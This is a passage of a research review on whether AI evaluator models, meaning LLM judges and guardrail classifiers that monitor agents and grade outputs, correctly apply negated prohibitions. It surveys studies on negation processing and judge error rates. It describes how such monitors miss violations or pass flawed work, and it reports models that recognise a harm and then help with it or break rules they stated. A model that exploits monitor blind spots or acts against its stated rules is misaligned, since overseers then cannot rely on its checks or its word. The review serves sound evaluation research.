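# Do evaluator models understand negation well enough to enforce prohibitions?

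## What must an evaluator do to enforce a "do not" rule?

An evaluator model is an AI model that scores or judges an output, an image or an action against a stated rule. Developers use them where there is too much material for people to check, such as chatbot replies, generated pictures or a programming agent's commands. Many of the rules are prohibitions, which state what must not be done or be present. To enforce a prohibition, an evaluator has to interpret the word "not" correctly and do several other things that have little to do with grammar.

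Evaluators do much of this work while other models are still in development. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists comparing and scoring models, curating synthetic training data, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a higher score. An evaluator's mistakes matter most in reinforcement learning, because training then encourages whatever the evaluator wrongly approves. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) used a model to judge whether robots and simulated agents had completed their tasks. The model took short video clips and answered questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?", and the answer could serve as a reward or as a grade.

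Other evaluators monitor deployed systems. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal model that checks generated images and the output of the video generator Sora 2, and blocks unsafe results in real time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now sends its actions through a classifier by default on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of the commands, and the classifier blocked 937.

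### Four types of evaluator

An image-text matching model converts an image and a text into separate vectors (lists of numbers) and scores how closely the vectors align. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026) used it to check whether synthetic pictures of roadwork accidents matched the incident descriptions they were based on. Even an unrelated image and text get a positive score, so a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with a baseline.

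A multimodal judge is a generative model that answers questions about an image or video. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, ask such a judge two yes/no questions. The first is whether the picture fits the rest of the description, and the second is whether it contains the unwanted object. The correct answer to the second question is "no".

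A language-model judge is a language model prompted to decide whether a text or a record of actions meets a criterion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats: a score for a single response, a choice between two responses, and a comparison with a reference answer. The single-response format suits most prohibitions, with the score reduced to pass or fail.

A guardrail model is a classifier that screens inputs, outputs or actions against a written policy. Older moderation classifiers inferred the policy from thousands of labelled examples, as OpenAI explains, without being given its text. gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes both the policy and the content as input and reasons about how the policy applies. A classifier that isn't given the rule's text can't misread the "not" in it, but it needs retraining whenever the rule changes.

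### One rule, four steps

Take the rule "do not put the kettle on the stove", a robot at work in a kitchen, and an evaluator that watches the video. The evaluator has to:

1. work out what the rule forbids;
2. find the kettle, the stove and the relevant movements;
3. decide whether the forbidden condition holds;
4. turn that answer into a verdict of the right sign, so that "yes, the robot put the kettle on the stove" becomes "fail".

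A model need not compute these steps separately. CLIP, for example, combines them all into a single number. But each step can fail in its own way, producing errors that look different to an outside observer.

The crudest error in working out the rule is to drop the "not". The evaluator then approves when a robot puts the kettle on the stove, and its verdicts are all reversed. A subtler error is to misjudge the scope of "not", which is the part of the sentence it applies to, or the boundaries of the act. An evaluator may then judge plain cases correctly but fail on one kind of case, such as robots that push the kettle onto the stove without lifting it.

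An evaluator's errors in finding things depend on the scene. If a cupboard door hides the kettle for the two seconds that matter, the evaluator reports no violation. Evaluators can also miss things in written records. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a rule that required a programmer to merge similar tests. The judge, GPT-5.4, noticed some merged tests, overlooked the repetitive ones that broke the rule, and passed the work. Prohibitions are especially vulnerable to such errors because confirming compliance requires searching the whole record, while a single sighting is enough to prove a violation.

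After finding both objects, the evaluator must still distinguish "on" from "beside" or "above". Mistakes here are most likely with near misses and awkward camera angles. A bias towards answering "yes, it is there" also causes errors. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a judge that accepted 10.4% of absent elements but rejected only 0.1% of present ones. This bias makes the judge too lenient when checking for required elements, and would make it too harsh when checking for forbidden ones if it carried over to that task.

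People who write grading prompts evidently expect evaluators to confuse meeting a criterion with being a good response. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, gives some criteria negative points because they describe something bad. Its grader prompt, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reproduces, explains that a good response should receive "false" on such a criterion. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark for legal tasks, devotes several paragraphs to the same instruction. The template in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) avoids some of this difficulty by having the policy writer describe forbidden content without negation, under a heading that marks it as a violation, and state what 0 and 1 mean.

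A sign error and a dropped "not" produce the same wrong verdict. To tell them apart, a tester has to ask the evaluator what the rule forbids and where the robot put the kettle. If both answers are right but the verdict is wrong, the evaluator made a sign error.

Verdicts alone can leave it unclear why an evaluator failed to apply a negated rule. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept each HealthBench conversation and response fixed and reversed the criterion, so the verdict should have flipped every time. It flipped in 16.8% of pairs in the set named after the Gemma model and 32.2% in the set named after LLaMA. Judges could produce this pattern by ignoring negations, or by grading the general quality of the response with little attention to the criterion. Some of the reversed criteria may also have been faulty, since a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them and the manual check was only qualitative.

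### An early design that left the sign to the code

Using language models to predict violations has a history in safe reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost, which rises with each violation, within a budget. An expert normally writes the cost function by hand for each constraint. Prakash and colleagues (2020) instead trained a checker on known violations. Yang and colleagues trained a model to identify the entities that a constraint concerns.

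Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, dropped the need for known violations. GPT-3.5 first condensed a wordy constraint to its core. A smaller language model then turned the constraint and a text description of the agent's situation into vectors, h_c and h_o, and a fixed formula gave the predicted cost:

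cost = 1 if cosine similarity(h_c, h_o) > T, otherwise 0

If the constraint is about lava and the description is about stepping on lava, their vectors are similar and the agent receives a penalty. The similarity threshold T was 0.4 in a grid world with lava, water and grass, and 0.55 in a robot navigation task.

This formula doesn't require the encoder to understand "not". Every constraint in the experiments was a prohibition, so the programmers could decide in advance that similarity means violation. An encoder that ignored negation might do perfectly well here, but it would fail if the same rulebook contained both "stay on the grass" and "stay off the grass".

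On the grid world, the predictor caught 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of its alarms were correct. On a harder layout, agents broke the constraint 3.2 times per episode with the condensing step and 6.8 times without it. Lou and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly whether the agent had broken the constraint. Both did worse than the similarity formula, though those models are several generations old.

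### Understanding, obeying and judging

Three abilities are easy to confuse. Understanding a negated sentence, such as "the kettle is not on the stove", means being able to tell which situations fit it. Obeying a prohibition means, for example, keeping the kettle off the stove. Judging whether someone else obeyed means looking at what they did and returning the correct verdict.

A system can obey a prohibition by accident. A robot that never goes near the stove obeys the kettle rule whether or not it processed the words. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) had to design around this problem when they tested image generators in *NegT2IBench*. A request for "a cup that is not flying" usually yields a valid picture, because cups rarely fly, and a generator can satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench.

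Disobedience is equally weak evidence of misunderstanding. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) could detect "not" in the early layers of a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, yet the robot still did the forbidden task in most runs. Detecting the word doesn't show that the model understood it, but does show that the model had registered it. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found a 9.3-percentage-point gap in compliance between constraints that clash with a model's default coding patterns and constraints that fit them. It suggests that "do not use Y" is harder to follow than "use X" because the model must suppress a pattern that is already active.

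A model can also judge a request correctly and still act wrongly. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured how often models recognised a harm and then helped with it, and found rates from 4% for trafficking to 79% for surveillance. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), GPT-4.1 stated that it would refuse burglary requests unconditionally, then advised a user who wanted to take over a piece of a neighbour's yard. This may not count as burglary, in which case the example shows a dispute about what the rule covers. But the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same gap between what models know and what they do, and reports that it widens sharply once they act as autonomous agents.

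A comprehension test states the facts in a sentence, while an evaluator has to extract them from a video or a long log. An evaluator can also sometimes return the right verdict without understanding "not", as the similarity formula shows. Evaluators therefore need their own tests, such as *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which measures how well models judge whether responses followed their instructions.

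One sentence may have to serve two of these purposes. A project's CLAUDE.md file contains plain-language instructions that the agent loads. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, an instruction in that file such as "never force push" (do not overwrite shared version history) steers both the agent and the classifier that checks it. If the two models share a weakness, they could misread the instruction in the same way. For actions that must never run, Anthropic points users to deny rules, which block matching commands before they reach the classifier.

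### Missed violations and false alarms

A missed violation is a case that breaks the rule but that the evaluator passes, and a false alarm is a case that obeys the rule but that the evaluator flags. These terms are less ambiguous than "false positive", which in content moderation usually means harmless material that a filter flags, but in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* means an unmet requirement that the judge passes.

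Suppose the kitchen robot works through 1,000 episodes and puts the kettle on the stove in 20 of them. The table compares four imaginary evaluators. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations that the evaluator catches and the share of compliant episodes that it passes.

| Evaluator | Missed violations (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
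| Passes everything | 20 | 0 | 98% | 50% |
| Flags everything | 0 | 980 | 2% | 50% |
| Sees perfectly but ignores "not" | 20 | 980 | 0% | 0% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 2 | 49 | 94.9% | 92.5% |

The evaluator that passes everything has the highest accuracy in the table, even though it is useless. The evaluator that ignores "not" gets every episode wrong, but it is the easiest to repair because reversing its verdicts would make it perfect. Balanced accuracy ranks the four evaluators more sensibly, and Du and colleagues used it because the numbers of successes and failures were unequal. However, it does not show that 49 of the last evaluator's 67 alarms are false, which is a problem in practice.

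On a real benchmark, Llama Guard 2, one of Meta's guardrail models, behaved almost like the constant evaluator that passes everything. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, paired records of web agents with rules such as "Do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step". Violations made up 42.4% of the pairs, so passing everything would have given 57.6% accuracy. Llama Guard 2 reached 57.5%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.0016 out of a possible 1.

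Three other Llama Guard versions flagged nearly everything. Their accuracy was about 42% and their F1 about 0.595, the same F1 an evaluator would get by always answering "violation" (2 × 0.424 / (1 + 0.424)). Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, got 66% of the cases right but had an F1 of only 0.42. F1 can therefore be misleadingly high for an evaluator that flags everything, as accuracy can be for one that passes everything. Wen and colleagues attribute the skew to the broad safety categories these guardrails learned in training. The result is not evidence about negation in particular.

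For some policies, any guard program will either let through some forbidden outputs or block some permitted ones. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves this for language models that can output any finite string. A guard can avoid both errors only if some algorithm can tell, for any given output, whether it breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. An algorithm can check a rule about a kettle and a stove, so an evaluator that gets it wrong has failed at one of the four steps.

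## Do language models take "not" into account when they read?

Early language models completed many simple sentences as if "not" were absent. The word nearly always shifts current models' internal scores, but often too little to change the answer. How often this happens depends heavily on the wording of the question.

### A short history

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested BERT, a Google model that predicts missing words. The main test used 72 short sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___", with "bird" and "tree" as the candidate endings. BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negated ones, so it rated "bird" as more likely than "tree" even after "A robin is not a". The sentences came from a 1983 experiment in which people's brain responses, measured a fraction of a second after the last word,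 were also insensitive to negation.

BERT did much better when the negated sentence was something a person might say. The larger of two versions preferred the true ending in all the natural negated sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", and in none of the unnatural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ___". This extra set had only 16 items. Ettinger suspected that BERT had seen more statements of the natural kind in training. If so, its success is weak evidence that it understood "not".

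Larger models didn't solve the problem at first. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave models sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___" and measured how often they supplied a word like "painkiller", which would be right only without the negation. Among the GPT-Neo models, the smallest of which had 125 million parameters, these errors rose with size, which Truong and colleagues connect to larger models memorising more of their training text. Errors also rose sharply when the prompt first stated the affirmative sentence, because the models tended to repeat it. On most tests of whether one negated sentence follows from another, models did worse than chance. Only the latest models with instruction tuning (extra training on following requests) did better than chance.

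CondaQA, a reading test from 2022, uses more natural material, starting from Wikipedia passages that contain a negation. According to *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), each question comes with the original passage and three edited versions: one paraphrases the negation, one changes its scope and one removes it. A model that ignores the negation can't answer correctly across all the versions.

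Since then, instruction tuning has become standard, and many models reason step by step before answering. The best of them can now apply negated rules without error in at least one demanding test. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) gave models sets of rules of the form "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true", told them which formal meaning of "not" applied, and asked whether a conclusion followed. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 480 prompts correctly. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the meaning of "not".

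### Models that repeat the original answer

Claude Sonnet 5 does far worse on questions that look much easier. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions from six existing benchmarks. The questions covered facts about the world (PopQA and RippleEdits), reasoning problems (PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds) and pictures (GQA and PTR). For example, "What is the capital of India?" became "What is not the capital of India?", with further versions using "isn't", "never" and "by no means". After filtering out faulty items, they had 105,048 pairs, half of which they kept for the final test.

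They counted only the cases in which the model had answered the original question correctly, so ignorance can't explain the errors. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, had argued for separating ignorance from failure to process negation, which they called "negation blindness". The table shows how often each model gave the same answer to the original and negated questions.

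| Model | Repeated its original answer | Accuracy on original questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3-27B (open) | 37.4% | 44.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (closed) | 39.7% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open) | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 52.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 3-12B (open) | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| OLMo 3-7B (open, text only) | 54.0% | 32.4% |
| Gemma 3-4B (open) | 60.9% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B (open, text only) | 71.1% | 39.3% |

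Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones, the reverse of the 2023 trend. But closed models had no clear advantage over open ones, and GPT-5.6 Luna did about as badly as a 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Luna's repetition rate ranged from 39% on the GQA picture questions to 68% on SynthWorlds.

When models did change their answer, they nearly always picked something of the right type, such as another city in place of Madrid. They repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. If they were working out what to exclude, knowing the answer well ought to have helped them avoid it.

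### How much does this show about checking a rule?

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question. Almost anything answers it and hardly anyone would ask it, so a model might reasonably treat "not" as a typo and reply "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues' filtering didn't remove such questions. They told the filter model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check grammar, clarity and scope, and not to reject a question for being unusual in conversation. Some of the repetition may therefore be the same effect that Ettinger saw with unnatural sentences.

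Correcting a presumed typing error can't easily explain all of this, though. Each model has favourite answers that it gives to many negated questions of the same type. Gemma 3-12B changed its answer 53.2% of the time when its favourite differed from the original answer, but only 34.2% of the time when the two were the same. That gap would be hard to explain if the model were only correcting a typo.

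Luna both filtered the questions and was tested on them. As the filter, it judged every retained question to be clear and to negate the whole of the original. But when tested, it repeated its original answer to the negated question in about half of the cases where it had answered the original correctly. During filtering, Luna saw both questions side by side and was told that the dataset was about negation, which must have helped. Even so, a model's answer to a negated question is a poor guide to how well it can interpret the negation when asked directly.

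An evaluator's task also differs in that it doesn't have to come up with an alternative to Madrid. It only has to decide whether the rule allows the answer or action it is given. The rule-following test by Bao and colleagues is closer to this, and Claude Sonnet 5 made no errors on it. The 39.7% in the table doesn't measure the share of prohibitions that Claude Sonnet 5 would enforce backwards.

### The same negation in two wordings

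Yes/no questions are closer to a rule check, but they bring a different problem. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on short inferences with words such as "probably" and "must". In one item, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the conclusion is that Savir will probably be there. A question about the conclusion can negate "correct" with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that...?") or with a separate word ("Is it not correct that...?"). Hasan and colleagues count "no" as the right answer to both.

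Across all models, accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Some of the strongest models had the largest gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%, and the open model Gemma 4 31B from 91.5% to 37.2%. Four small models did slightly better with "not", and several others barely changed because they gave almost the same answer to everything. DeepSeek-R1 32B, for example, answered "yes" to 98.3% of the questions in either wording.

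Sonnet's accuracy of 17.5% is much worse than guessing on a yes/no question, so it must have interpreted the "not" questions in a consistent way that the scoring counted as wrong. It could have ignored "not", or it could have taken "Is it not correct that...?" as a request for agreement, as an English speaker often would, and said "yes" to mean "it is correct". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. The two explanations predict the same answers, and neither fits all the results. Models scored 56.5% on "Is it not probable that...?", about the same as on the prefix questions, even though it has the same rhetorical reading. They scored only 29.2% on "Does it not follow that...?"

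Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever the model allowed it, so these figures describe immediate answers and may overstate the problem for evaluators that reason first. Whatever the cause, anyone writing a checking prompt faces the risk that two phrasings a programmer would treat as interchangeable can produce opposite verdicts from the same model.

### What happens to "not" inside the model

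All of these models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms the information held at each word. At the last word, the model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, with higher logits meaning higher probabilities.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, looked at these scores in six open models, using 648 pairs of prompts. Each pair has an affirmative prompt P+, such as "An animal that can fly is a", and a negated prompt P−, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". Each also has a right answer for the affirmative prompt, y+ ("bird"), and one for the negated prompt, y− ("dog", say). The lead of y− over y+ after a prompt P is:

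lead(P) = score of y− after P − score of y+ after P

Two measures follow from it:

accuracy on negated prompts = share of pairs where lead(P−) > 0

sensitivity = share of pairs where lead(P−) > lead(P+)

Suppose "bird" outscores "dog" by 6 points after the affirmative prompt and by 1 point after the negated one. The model is sensitive to the negation on this pair, because "cannot" correctly shifted the scores toward "dog", but it counts as inaccurate because "bird" still scores higher.

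Real models behave like this much of the time. The six models were right on 92% to 97% of affirmative prompts and only 45% to 58% of negated ones, yet their sensitivity was between 95% and 98%. Sensitivity is a lenient measure because it counts even the smallest shift in the right direction. But a model that ignored "not" could not produce the right shift in so many pairs, so these models do take the word into account.

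#### The shortcut

Zhou and colleagues trace many of the wrong answers to attention heads in the middle-to-late layers. These heads raise the score of "bird" because it is associated with "fly", regardless of the negation. To test this, they disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards by letting the last position attend only to itself and to the meaningless token that starts every prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral 7B. Accuracy on affirmative prompts changed little.

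So part of the model was already computing better answers than it output. But about a third of the negated prompts still went wrong after the repair, even though these figures are for whichever layer worked best on those same prompts. The bias seems to arise early in training. Across checkpoints from OLMo 2's training, accuracy on negated prompts dropped steeply at first and then partly recovered.

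#### Suppression or construction

A model could get from "not a gas" to "solid" in two ways. It could think of states of matter and then push down the score of "gas", which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could build an internal representation of "not a gas" that itself favours solids and liquids, which they call construction. They found evidence of both, in roughly this order:

1. Attention in the early layers copies information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase. By the fourth layer of Llama 3.1-8B, a simple classifier could tell "gas" from "not gas" at that position almost perfectly.
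2. Attention in the middle layers, around layer 14, passes the combination to the last position. Its output there already favours words such as "solid" for "not gas", or "inland" for "not located near the ocean".
3. The same attention also pushes down words related to the negated phrase, such as "Europeans" when the phrase is "Europe".
4. Later feed-forward networks turn the general idea into specific answers, such as "metal".

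Another language model labelled the words whose scores the middle layers raised or lowered. It found words related to the negated meaning among those raised in over 80% of examples, and words related to the original phrase among those lowered in over 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on constructing the negated meaning than on suppressing the original phrase. The criterion for counting an example was generous, since one related word among the top ten in any of nine layers was enough.

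#### Do the two accounts agree?

Yoon and colleagues describe a similar route through Gemma 3-12B. Information about "not" first reaches words like "the capital of" and then, in the middle layers, the last position. There it weakens the attention heads that would retrieve "Madrid", causes other heads to promote cities in general, and causes certain feed-forward neurons to promote a particular city such as Paris.

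The two studies agree that models register negation, that negation affects the answer indirectly, and that it makes the original answer less likely and an alternative more likely. They disagree about the alternative. Zhou and colleagues argue that the model represents what "not Y" means, whereas Yoon and colleagues found that the promoted candidate was mostly the model's default answer for the category, whichever answer it had to exclude. That finding explains why models do so badly when the default is itself the excluded answer.

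Some of the evidence for construction fits either account. When "not in Asia" promotes "America", the model may have worked out what lies outside Asia, or it may favour America regardless of which continent is excluded. Varying the excluded continent would show whether the promoted one changes. The tasks also differ in how many alternatives the negation leaves. "Not a gas" leaves two familiar ones, which a model could plausibly represent as a concept, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world.

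They also explain failure differently. Zhou and colleagues blame a separate shortcut that overrides a working mechanism, whereas Yoon and colleagues find the mechanism itself too weak. In Gemma 3-12B, one important head's attention to the words that identify the answer fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Artificially strengthening the changes that negation produces changed 42% of the repeated answers. Both causes could operate at once, and a shortcut could explain many of the remaining 58%.

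Yoon and colleagues suspect that confident answers are harder to overturn because the model retrieves them more strongly, and they designed a training objective around the link with confidence. However, their direct test didn't find stronger retrieval in the failures. The details also vary between models. Subtracting the average effect of "not" at layer 24 made Gemma 3-12B return to its original answer 42% of the time, up from 5%, but in Qwen3.5-9B the rate rose only from 1% to 12%. Both teams studied the internals of models with at most 12 billion parameters, so the largest models may work differently.

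### Understanding a ban and still breaking it

A model that reads a prohibition correctly can still break it when the forbidden output is the natural one. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. An example is to ask for the capital of France while forbidding "Paris". Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give the word if nothing forbade it. The chance of a violation rose with P₀ roughly as follows:

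chance of violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

This gives about 5% for a word the model would almost never have produced and about 45% for one it would certainly have produced. Individual questions varied widely around the curve.

The ban usually had a strong effect. Among words with a P₀ of at least 0.8, it lowered the probability by 0.90 on average when the model complied and by 0.19 when it didn't. In 40% of all failures, the ban clearly reduced the word's probability, but not enough. In another 27% of failures, naming the word made it more likely, compared with 13% of successes. Such increases were typical of the few failures with low P₀, where the model would probably not have produced the word without the instruction.

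*Don't Think of the White Bear* found a similar rebound across nine models. It lasted longer in models that distinguished more sharply between neutral and negative wordings, so this ability evidently didn't keep them from saying the forbidden word. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* found a similar conflict between constraints and coding habits, and changing how the prompt formatted the constraint didn't remove it.

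Lower probability shows only that the ban influenced the model. Better evidence of understanding comes from rules against using a particular letter. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) sorted the failures of 15 models by cause. In 46 of its 146 failures, Claude Opus 4.7 broke the rule by restating it in words that contained the forbidden letter. A model that writes "I will not use the letter e" has identified the rule correctly, even though the sentence breaks it. In 443 of its 493 failures, GPT-5.2 explained that the task was impossible and used the letter in the explanation. The other 50 were ordinary attempts that went wrong.

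Reasoning before answering helps with this kind of control. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tested models on *Taboo*, a game in which players describe a word without saying certain related words, and found that they mostly obeyed once the prompt stated the rules. With reasoning on, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b no longer used the exact forbidden words, and its only violations were related forms, as "baker" would be if "bake" were forbidden. With reasoning off, its compliance fell to 72.2%.

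An evaluator doesn't face quite the same difficulty, because it doesn't have to hold back a word of its own. To catch a forbidden "Paris" in someone else's answer, it has to detect the word and output "fail". A model that often breaks such a ban could therefore still be good at enforcing it. It would face a similar difficulty only if one verdict were already much more likely before it read the evidence, for instance because nearly everything it checks passes.

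## Do language-model judges apply negative rules correctly?

Strong language-model judges rarely miss a deliberate violation of a simple written rule. They more often wrongly fail answers that comply. However, few tests score negative rules separately from positive ones, and one alarming result about prohibitions depended heavily on how the researchers counted the answers.

### Do prohibitions become permissions?

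Elkins and Chun (2026), in *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, tested whether models' moral judgments stay the same when the wording changes from "should" to "should not". They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, two each from medicine, finance, law, the military, business, education and science. Eight models came from US companies, four came from Chinese companies, and the other four were small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

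In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just done a job for a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to answer "agree" or "disagree" to a proposal about what he should do. Each model answered four versions of each proposal 30 times, which produced about 27,000 usable answers.

Disagreeing with "they should not rob the store" counts as endorsing the robbery. Elkins and Chun therefore convert every answer to a common scale:

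a = d if the proposal is affirmative

a = 1 − d if the proposal is negated

Here d is 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree", and a is 1 when the answer counts as endorsing the act. Their Negation Sensitivity Index is the gap between the extremes:

index = highest endorsement rate − lowest endorsement rate, across the four wordings

An index of 0 means the wording made no difference, and 1 means it changed endorsement from 0% to 100%. The eight US models, taken together, answered the robbery dilemma as follows.

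| Proposal | Agreed | Counted as endorsing robbery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They should rob the store | 40% | 40% |
| They should not rob the store | 2% | 98% |
| They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store | 44% | 44% |
| They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store | 100% | 0% |

The swing between the first two rows is 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58, and the index across all four rows is 0.98 − 0 = 0.98. The first two rows are the cleaner test of negation because the last two proposals also introduce the daughter and a condition.

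Ignoring "not" can't explain those two rows, because a model that ignored it would have agreed with "should not rob" 40% of the time, and these models agreed only 2% of the time. Some "disagree" answers may have been rejections of the robbery itself, since the prompt never defined what the models were agreeing or disagreeing with.

Elkins and Chun also use a measure that shows the direction of the error:

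deviation = share agreeing with "should" + share agreeing with "should not" − 1

A consistent model scores 0. The small open models averaged −0.54, because they agreed with only about a quarter of the proposals in either wording. Either ignoring "not" or a general tendency to disagree would produce this pattern. The US models averaged −0.08, but errors in opposite directions on different dilemmas can cancel out in the average. On the robbery dilemma, their deviation was 0.40 + 0.02 − 1 = −0.58.

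In a military dilemma, the small open models endorsed firing on a building 100% of the time under both "should" and "should not". Under the formula, this means they always agreed with "should fire" and always disagreed with "should not fire", as a model that understood "not" would. The result therefore doesn't support Elkins and Chun's description of the models as ignoring the negation.

### What human coders found

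In the first version of the paper, the counted endorsement rate among the small open models rose from 24% for "should" to 77% for "should not", and Elkins and Chun concluded that many models "interpret negated instructions as affirmations". The revised version keeps the title but claims only that the models' moral judgments are unstable, mainly because people had read some of the responses by then.

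Two trained annotators read 198 responses, including the models' reasons, and coded each as supporting the act, opposing it, calling it permissible but not required, expressing uncertainty or refusing to answer. The agree/disagree formula had counted 102 of these responses as endorsements, and the annotators disagreed with that classification for 39 of them (38%). In 25 of the 39, the model's reasoning opposed the act.

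After weighting for the make-up of the sample, support for the act was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not", so simple negation didn't turn prohibitions into permissions. But support reached 42% under the compound wording, as in "they should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store". These comparisons are rough, since only 48 of the coded responses were to affirmative proposals.

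A person can consistently reject both "he should rob the store" and "he should not rob the store" by holding that robbery is permissible but not required. The formula would be unfair to models that answered this way, but the annotators found only one such response, so this explains very little of the overcount.

Outright contradictions between the decision and the reasoning were much more common, occurring in 26 of the 198 responses (13%). The rate was 32% for the small open models, 4.5% for the US models and 3% for the Chinese ones. The required format made models state their decision before giving any reasons. When an evaluator contradicts itself in this way, software that records only the verdict will store the opposite of what a person reading only the explanation would conclude.

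Elkins and Chun also tried to replace the annotators with a language-model judge. GPT-4o-mini distinguished support from opposition well, with F1 scores of 0.878 and 0.877, but it scored 0 on the other three categories. Its average over all five was 0.351, below the required 0.70. This average is harsh because one category contained only one response, but the newer GPT-5-mini did no better and sorted everything into support or opposition. A judge that never answers "unclear" will give every borderline case a definite pass or fail.

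None of this directly measures how well models enforce rules. A model may reject "They should not rob the store" as a moral opinion, but an evaluator given the rule "do not rob the store" has to apply it. Elkins and Chun also chose dilemmas without an obvious right answer, and they describe any link to operating instructions as an untested hypothesis.

### Checking finished answers against a constraint

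*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that comes much closer to an evaluator's job. The paper measures how well chatbots keep to users' constraints over long conversations, using a language-model judge to score every reply. Canaverde and colleagues first checked whether such judges could be trusted. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each write one answer that satisfied the constraint and one that violated it. Four judges, which could reason before giving a verdict, then decided whether each answer satisfied its constraint.

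| Judge | False alarms (compliant answers failed) | Missed violations (violating answers passed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 15.1% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 11.9% | 1.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 8.9% | 1.3% |

All four judges were far better at catching violations than at recognising compliance. This matters most when violations are rare. If 20 of 1,000 answers broke the rule, gpt-oss-120b would catch nearly all 20 but would also flag about 113 of the 980 compliant answers, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong.

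The true false-alarm rates may be lower than reported. A model trying to avoid all pronouns can easily let one slip, in which case the judge was right to fail the answer, and Canaverde and colleagues checked only a subset by hand. The true missed-violation rates are probably higher than reported, because a model told to break a rule tends to break it blatantly. The constraints had also been filtered to remove those on which judges often disagreed, and three of the four judges in the table had done the filtering.

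The constraints include prohibitions such as "Don't use any pronouns", but Canaverde and colleagues don't report separate results for them. Their results still allow a rough upper estimate of how often the judges missed violations of negative constraints. Four of the 50 example constraints they list (8%) contain a negation. If that share is typical, the judges would have missed between 9% and 21% of these violations even if every violation they missed involved a negative constraint. A judge that ignored "not" would have missed nearly all of them. The examples may not be representative, but these judges probably don't just ignore negation.

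### Criteria that describe faults

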